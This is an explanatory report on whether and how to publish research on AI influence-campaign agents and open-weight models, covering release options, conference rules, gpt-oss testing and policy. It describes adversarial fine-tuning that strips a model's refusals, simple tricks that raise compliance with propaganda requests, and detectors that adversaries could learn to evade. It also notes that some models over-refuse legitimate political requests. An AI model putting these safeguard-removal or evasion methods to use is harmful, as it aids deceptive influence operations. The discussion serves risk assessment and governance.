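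A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study it. The team argued that a text generator is the best detector of its own output, which would be a strong reason to release generators. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this. Its best detector, which identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, was based on a different kind of model that is not designed to write text. Defenders may therefore get much of what they need without the generator. OpenAI released this detector too, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to learn to avoid detection.

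The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that GPT-2's staged release worked. The delay may have prevented harm, but the model may also have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the people misusing it may have been careful enough to avoid detection. Releasing the smaller models also weakened the case for withholding the larger ones, because motivated people could then replicate the results anyway, as Solaiman and colleagues write.

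The delay did produce nine months of research on detection and misuse, some of it by outsiders. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as buying time, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the developer chose, researchers might hesitate to report embarrassing results for fear of losing access.

### Six ways to publish

A team can choose a different option for each of its research materials. Full release puts the paper, instructions, code and data online for everyone, so other researchers can reproduce the work and find errors in it. For example, readers can see the order to coordinate that confounds Orlando and colleagues' comparison only because they printed their agents' instructions. But full release does nothing to prevent misuse. It fails badly if an operator connects the code to real accounts, because the team can't recall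 the copies. It also fails, though less seriously, if no defender ever uses the code.

Publishing the paper without the prompts or code keeps a ready-made tool away from amateurs and makes a firm do some of its own trial and error. But it hinders scientists more than skilled operators, because a scientist checking a result needs the same system, while an operator can use any system that works. If another team rebuilt IO Factory, whose prompts Olejnik and colleagues did not print, and got a smaller shift in beliefs, nobody could tell whether the original result was wrong or the copy was inaccurate. Withholding the prompts and code also fails to prevent misuse when a system is easy to rebuild, as the Brown students showed with GPT-2, and coding models have since made rebuilding much easier.

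Gated access gives the sensitive materials only to people the team, or someone acting for it, has vetted. This prevents casual misuse while still allowing some independent checking. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a version for papers claiming that a leading AI model is safe. If releasing the evidence would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it, and the authors would publish a summary and justify what they left out. The panel could also decide that the material wasn't sensitive. This is only a proposal, but it would suit a study of campaign agents well because it would stop authors from using danger as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

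Sharing a model only with selected partners is difficult in practice. OpenAI negotiated each GPT-2 agreement separately, which Solaiman and colleagues concluded would not scale. They suggested vetting people once for several models, as genetics researchers do with sensitive data. They also noted that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

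Vetting is especially difficult for this subject. IntelEye calls its thousand fake accounts defensive research and could have made the same claim in an application. But strict vetting may exclude a small fact-checking group in a country that few university researchers study.

Delaying publication and giving advance notice is a practice from computer security, where researchers tell a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports advice to hold briefings before publication and to time disclosure around the fix. The delay protects users while the defender works on a fix, and it limits scrutiny of the research only temporarily. It suits a study that finds a gap in a particular platform's defences.

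Notifying platforms before publication suits most simulations badly, because they don't reveal a specific flaw for a company to fix. Platforms may also ignore the notice, as most did when the NATO centre contacted them. A team should therefore set the publication date in advance, so that a company can't delay the paper by doing nothing. Notifying three large platforms leaves out the smaller ones, which operators can turn to.

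A team can publish only a summary of its findings and keep its data and method private, including the design and how to tune it. Operators still hear that the approach works, and readers can't judge whether it really does. The blog post about IO Factory had the same weakness, but its readers could turn to the full paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues sensibly suggest that authors who can't show their evidence even in confidence should make correspondingly weaker claims. Under that rule, such a team could say that it saw agents coordinate in a simulation, but not that autonomous propaganda has arrived.

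Publishing nothing gives the most protection against misuse, provided that nobody on the team talks and nobody else makes the same discovery. But outsiders then can't correct the work, and other researchers may waste months repeating it. Withholding also fails if operators already know the result, because it then keeps only defenders from learning it. The case for withholding is strongest when the research finds a reliable way around a platform's defences that nobody can fix, though even then the team can tell the platform privately.

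### What conferences and professional bodies ask for

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives general advice from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations. The group asks researchers to state what their work adds, why they did it, what harm might follow and how much computing it used. The computing figure helps reviewers estimate who could repeat the work. The discussion of harm should focus on the new capability instead of repeating a stock paragraph about the dangers of AI. A small advance needs only a short statement. The group also advises research leaders to raise these questions when a project starts, while the team can still change its design, and to praise people who point out risks.

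Partnership on AI recommends that conferences make two separate judgements. Ordinary reviewers would assess whether the authors had thought seriously about consequences, and a different process would decide whether the risk justifies delaying or withholding the paper. This is sensible because an expert on language models may know nothing about how influence-for-hire firms work. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that its advice carries risks, including a false sense of security and less open science.

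Conferences have adopted parts of this advice. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors to say whether others could use their approach for harmful deception, or for impersonating public figures and influencing political processes. The handbook suggests the 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues as further reading. It calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept, but it also requires enough information to reproduce the results. Authors can sometimes meet that requirement by describing their code instead of releasing it. According to the conference's call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers mainly see papers that the programme committee has flagged, and only the committee decides what to accept.

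Language-processing conferences give similar guidance. The checklist of ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, mentions gated release, publishing defences along with attacks, and monitoring for misuse. Under ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, ordinary reviewers and chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, even though specialist committees exist.

Computer-security conferences have the most detailed rules, which have recently changed. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX required authors to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and that their plans after publication were ethical. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 symposium, makes the ethics appendix optional but strongly encourages it. Authors must still include an appendix explaining how to obtain their code and data, and if they can make these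 materials public, they must do so before final acceptance.

The 2027 rules do, however, let authors withhold material because of "adversarial risk" if they explain why. The conference urges them to show it to the reviewers anyway, which is a modest form of gated access. Under USENIX Security's earlier *Ethics and open science policy*, any paper risked rejection if its authors did not share their materials publicly and permanently. Authors can also ask the conference to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens in August 2027, which gives those who finish in January up to seven months to warn platforms. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

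Another security conference, ACM CCS, tells authors that approval from an ethics board is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". This guidance is useful for studies of simulated campaigns, which usually fall outside a board's remit.

The Web Conference, where Orlando and colleagues presented their study, invites papers for 2027 on manipulation campaigns, simulations with language-model agents, and whether such simulations are valid. It also says it follows the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists.

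All these rules often apply too late. Researchers in this field usually post a paper online before a conference has reviewed it, and USENIX explicitly allows this. Orlando and colleagues' paper was public in 2025, months before the conference where they presented it. Reviewers can still influence whether the code is released, or insist on a discussion of misuse, but by then the design is already public. So the research team itself has to make the most important decision, whether to publish the design, before it first posts the paper.

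### The options applied to a study of 1,000 agents

Suppose a team uses an unmodified open-weight model to run 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated users. It finds that the agents coordinate almost as well without a central manager as with one, and that a widely used detector misses them when each account posts rarely. Besides the paper, the team has the agents' instructions, the simulated platform, the coordination software, a labelled record of every post, and notes on months of trial and error.

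A careful advocate of openness would release almost everything, because operators can already get basic coordination software from a coding model, while defenders are short of labelled data. The advocate would describe the detector's failure prominently, since analysts who rely on that detector need to know about it. The advocate would withhold only the notes on trial and error, because other scientists need the settings behind the reported runs but don't need a guide to making the agents more convincing.

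A careful advocate of restriction accepts that the idea is already known, but worries about firms and amateurs who haven't got campaign agents to work. Reliable coordination software would solve the part they find hardest. Once released, the code can't be recalled, and it will become more dangerous each year as models improve. This advocate would publish enough for readers to judge the result, give platforms 90 days' notice, and ask an institution outside the team to control access to the rest.

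| Material | Advocate of openness | Advocate of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, including the detector's failure | Public at once | Public after 90 days' notice to platforms |
| Instructions that differ between the experiment's conditions | Public | Public |
| Persona instructions and the manager's guidance | Public | Vetted researchers |
| Simulated platform and belief measurements | Public | Public |
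| Coordination software | Public | Vetted researchers, with a review after a year |
| Labelled posts and network | Public | Public |
| Settings for the reported runs | Public | Vetted researchers |
| Other notes on trial and error | Withheld | Withheld |

Both would also insist on a press release which says that the users were simulated and how far their beliefs moved.

Misuse risk and defensive value conflict less than the usual debate suggests, and the labelled posts are the best example. Researchers can test detectors on them without running any agents, while old posts give little help to someone running an influence operation. Anyone can also use them to recalculate the paper's results, although only a new run can show whether the experiment would produce similar results again.

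They disagree mainly about the coordination software, and the break-even calculation shows how narrow that disagreement can be. Suppose both expect its release to help defenders prevent 1.5% of the harm from 20 campaigns. The advocate of openness thinks release would enable 0.1 extra campaigns, so defenders would need to prevent only 0.5% of the harm to break even, and release is worthwhile. The advocate of restriction thinks it would enable one extra campaign, which raises the break-even point to 4.8%. They would reach the same decision if they agreed on whether the number of extra campaigns is above or below 0.3.

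Before deciding, the team could test how much the code helps by giving a few programmers the paper, giving others the paper and the code, and timing how long each group takes to get a small set of agents coordinating on a closed network. The case for withholding the code is weak if it saves only a weekend, but the code is probably worth protecting if the programmers without it are still stuck after a month. The test would provide little evidence about the difficulty of finding an audience, which limits most real campaigns, but it would replace guesswork with evidence on the question that most divides the two advocates.

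Without that evidence, the case for withholding the coordination software is stronger, because the team can release it later but can't withdraw it once it is public. This depends on the promised review taking place, since a temporary restriction that nobody reviews becomes permanent. The case for publishing is stronger for the settings used in the reported runs, because outsiders need them to repeat the experiment and they are of limited use to an operator without the software. The arguments are more evenly balanced for the persona instructions. The team could publish a few complete examples and give the full set only to vetted researchers. Readers could then check for the kind of flaw that the Southern California instructions contained, and the team would avoid publishing a thousand ready-made identities.

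## Deciding whether to release the model weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights makes a single decision that covers every later user, including people who run influence operations, and can't reverse it. A research team, by contrast, can hold back its code and release it after a review.

### What a developer gives up

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't revoke access to its open-weight models after release or stop users from removing the safeguards. OpenAI also can't monitor private use. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so an operator can run it on a good laptop without a cloud company noticing.

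The developer also has to judge the model before anyone knows what people will do with it. Users build better software around the weights and find new ways to fine-tune them. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. If later tests of a hosted model show greater risk, the developer can tighten its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the developer's estimate from before release has to remain good enough for years.

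Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still be useful to governments, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting the export of weights that thousands of people have already copied clearly would not help.

Developers need not withhold every model. Releasing the weights is irreversible, but it can still be a good decision if the expected harm is small.

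### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers often test an open-weight model by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. They therefore trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could, before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

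The team first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. It then trained the model further in biology and in hacking:

- In biology, the modified model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on all but one of the company's own tests. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.
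- In hacking, the extra training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The test was unusually thorough, and outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11. The team did not give competing open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added. The team also kept the dangerous versions private and described their training only in general terms. This kind of partial publication would suit many studies of campaign agents.

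But OpenAI never tested the models for persuasion. The closest results in the model card are refusal scores. When OpenAI combined requests for abuse, disinformation or hate with known tricks for getting around refusals, the larger model gave a safe response 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 98.2%. Those tests used the intact models. OpenAI itself managed to train away refusals, so the scores are little guide to how a modified copy would respond.

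To run an equivalent test for influence operations, a developer could train a version of its model to be as persuasive as possible, have consenting adults talk to it, and compare the results with those for existing open-weight models. Hackenburg and colleagues have already worked out most of the method. Their technique made a small model much more persuasive, so testing only the version planned for release could greatly understate the risk. A second test would run a group of campaign agents in a closed simulation and measure how long they stay in character and coordinate without help.

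Cost is a weak objection to running a study with a few thousand paid participants. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost nearly $4 million at the 2024 rental price that Kapoor and colleagues cite, and the study would probably add only a small fraction of that.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025, four months before it released gpt-oss.

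OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks it still tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company did not explain which criterion persuasion fails to meet. The last seems most likely, because propaganda usually works slowly and platforms have time to respond.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures are reasonable for ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts, but they offer little protection with gpt-oss, which it released later and which anyone can host. An operator can train away the behaviour that the Model Spec describes, and OpenAI can't enforce its restrictions or investigate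 misuse on a private computer.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the clearer categories and attention to newer threats in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, while others had concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion at all, even as a subject for research. That objection is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

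OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, explicitly including influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is sensible for hosted models, since the harm depends on how people use them, but it leaves open-weight models with neither monitoring nor testing.

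*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again in August 2026 because a model had come close to the company's critical threshold for hacking. That threshold is unrelated to persuasion.

### How willingly open-weight models do political work

Outside researchers have tested some of what OpenAI left out. *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, May 2026) audited 31 open-weight models from ten families. The team works at the University of Southern California and includes Luca Luceri, who also worked on the simulation with ten campaign agents.

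They wrote 90 political opinions, nine on each of ten topics, from extreme left to extreme right. Each model wrote ten short social media posts for every opinion, 900 in total. Another model marked each post from 0 to 9 for how well it expressed the assigned opinion. A model's score is its average mark divided by 9, so a perfect score is 1.

The average across all models was 0.853, without any attempt to overcome their reluctance. The table gives a selection.

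| Model | Country | Parameters, in billions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 1.5B | United Arab Emirates | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 27 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Large | France | 123 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | China | 2 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 70 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 397 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | China | 27 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 1B | United States | 1 | 0.25 |

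Ruiz and colleagues write that 24 of the 31 models scored above 0.85, but their table shows 23. Either way, most models will write most political posts on request. Nearly all the models expressed left-wing opinions more faithfully than right-wing ones, especially on immigration and gender. The team also tried seven simple ways of overcoming a model's reluctance. Three raised scores on average and four lowered them, and what worked on one model often failed on another.

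A high score is not necessarily a fault. People are entitled to ask for help with a partisan post about taxes, and the model can't detect whether the person asking runs one account or a thousand. The scores also don't measure whether the posts would persuade anyone. A low score is ambiguous too, because a refusal and an incompetent post both get a zero. The human annotators who checked a sample often disagreed with each other, although the judging model matched their consensus fairly well.

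The audit did not include gpt-oss, DeepSeek, GLM or Gemma 4. IntelEye's agents reportedly used DeepSeek, and IO Factory used Gemma 4 for its main results. The team published its code and says its method represents how an operator might choose and adapt a model. The paper's ethics section deals with the offensive opinions but doesn't discuss whether the code could help an operator.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) uses material closer to real influence operations. The researchers collect claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, select those that would do the most harm if people believed them, and ask models to write posts supporting them. In July 2026 they reported results for 17 models, both open-weight and hosted. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither passed the claim on at full strength nor made it worse.

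Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model from Anthropic. The two DeepSeek V4 models passed on or worsened the claims in 62% and 67% of their responses. OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol passed claims on in 44.5% of its responses but never made one worse. The Ministral models made claims worse in more than 60% of their responses, for instance by inventing details. Some models scored high partly because they avoid political content in general, so integrity can make a model less useful to people with legitimate requests.

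Both studies tested models with their safeguards in place and left out many of the versions people run. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) notes that audits of political bias have covered almost no open-weight models fine-tuned for a particular region or culture. A developer can therefore pass an audit with the original model and not know how fine-tuned versions of it behave.

### Whether withholding one model changes anything

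The strongest argument for releasing a model's weights is that an operator who can't get them will use another model. The evidence supports this for writing posts. Most of the models in the Southern California audit will write them, and Olejnik and colleagues report that IO Factory also runs on other model families. An American developer could not have stopped the campaigns that ran on DeepSeek by withholding its own weights.

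The wide range of scores in *InfoOps Bench* doesn't rule out substitution, because an operator refused by one model can switch to a more willing one. The risk therefore depends on the most willing model that writes well enough. A careful developer's refusals mainly stop operators who don't try other models.

The substitution argument is weaker for harder tasks, such as the long group conversations that smaller models struggled with in the Southern California simulation. Releasing the first open-weight model that can keep hundreds of agents coordinated for months might therefore add a lot of risk, even if dozens of other models can write the posts.

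The argument also depends on the language. OpenAI gave its models a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The larger gpt-oss model got 84.6% right in French but only 62.4% in Yoruba, where the hosted o3 got 78.0%. This suggests that operators have fewer good substitutes in some languages, although the exam didn't test propaganda. An open-weight model that closed this gap would help Yoruba-speaking fact-checkers as well as anyone trying to deceive Yoruba speakers.

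Critics of the substitution argument reply that every developer could use it to excuse a release, since each can point to the others. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem, although they also relied on comparisons with existing models. They want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise make open-weight models dangerous even if each one seemed to add little risk.

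OpenAI's own rules include a version of the substitution argument. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

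Both sides have a point, because what a single developer gains by withholding a model is time. The harm it prevents is roughly

harm prevented = extra harm per month × months until someone releases an equal model

The table uses invented numbers and measures harm in campaigns.

| Model | Extra campaigns per month | Months until an equal model | Campaigns prevented by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
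| No better than existing open-weight models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly better at writing | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| First to run a long campaign reliably | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Withholding the first model achieves nothing, while withholding the third prevents real harm even though a competitor catches up within six months. The delay would be longer if several leading developers agreed to wait. The substitution argument is therefore sound for most models but weak for the few that lead in a capability operators need.

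### What openness offers

Researchers can repeat old experiments on exactly the same version of an open-weight model. They can also study its internal workings, which most providers of hosted models don't allow outsiders to do.

Defenders also have reasons to use open-weight models. A team that simulates a propaganda campaign on a hosted model may get refusals, or lose its account because the simulation looks like a real campaign. An election authority or a newspaper may also have leaked documents, or reports from people who have suffered harassment, that it can't send to a foreign company. With an open-weight model, it can analyse them on its own computers.

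OpenAI similarly argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. Its larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre processor. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that offer the best hosted ones, because customers can switch to a model that nobody can withdraw or make more expensive.

Some of these benefits don't require publishing the weights. A provider could keep old versions of a hosted model available to researchers and let vetted defenders simulate campaigns. But defenders would depend on the provider's goodwill, and small organisations outside the richest countries would probably be the last to get access.

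For an ordinary new model, these benefits outweigh the small addition to what operators can already do. A developer has reason to wait if its model is clearly better than any open-weight model at persuasion or long-term coordination. It could offer the model as a hosted service for several months and study how people misuse it before deciding about the weights. This would provide the monitoring that OpenAI prefers to pre-release tests, while the developer can still act on what it learns. Monitoring would miss operators who avoid hosted models, so it should supplement a worst-case test rather than replace one.

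### European law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including language models, to document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence, the Act waives most of the documentation but still requires the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

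The waiver doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as having it. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

The safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. But according to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

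The models in this debate may well fall below the threshold. One of the processors that trained gpt-oss-120b can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use. Even if the processors had run at full speed throughout, the total would be

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

which is about three quarters of the threshold. A model the size of the one in IO Factory would need roughly 54 trillion word fragments of training text to reach it, by a common rule of thumb. Europe's rules on manipulation therefore apply to the strongest models, while operators may need only a good-enough one.

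The Act also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A closed simulation easily fits this description. A team that fine-tunes a model to run campaigns and then publishes the weights for anyone to use would have a much weaker claim.

### US policy

American policy has favoured open release under both recent administrations. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

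The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because they could spread American technology and values abroad. It left the decision about release to developers. The plan also called for the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk, which made official tests less likely to cover influence operations.

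In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that allows the government access to certain powerful models for review up to 30 days before their release. In August, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary tests that exempts American developers' open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

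The White House's AI review exempts American open-weight models and tests closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption is odd because nobody can recall open weights after release, while providers can withdraw closed models. It makes more sense if the government's main worry is hacking and closed models are better at it. But a review that selects models for their hacking ability would probably miss one that is unusually good at running influence operations.

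Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight models are missing from the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security, so the exemption also doesn't mean that they are a top priority.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Zhou instead describes procurement bans, support for American competitors, and technical measures by companies such as Anthropic to stop others from copying their models' abilities. A procurement ban may keep a model the government doesn't trust out of its offices, but it doesn't stop an influence operator from downloading the same model.

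California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. An influence operation that gradually makes people distrust one another would not meet that definition.

### China's position

China's government supports open models as both industrial policy and diplomacy. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for international open-source communities and wider sharing of AI technology. The next month, its "AI Plus" plan for the domestic economy also promoted open-source development. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release weights, since a free model can win users abroad who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese service.

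China regulates AI services more tightly than model downloads. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public. A separate rule has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules don't apply to an operator abroad who runs a Chinese model privately.

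The controls seem to affect how the models behave elsewhere. Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts based on factually grounded criticism of China. Apart from GLM 5.2, the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than with comparable harmless claims. These models can refuse political requests, but their refusals protect the Chinese government better than the foreign publics that influence operations target.
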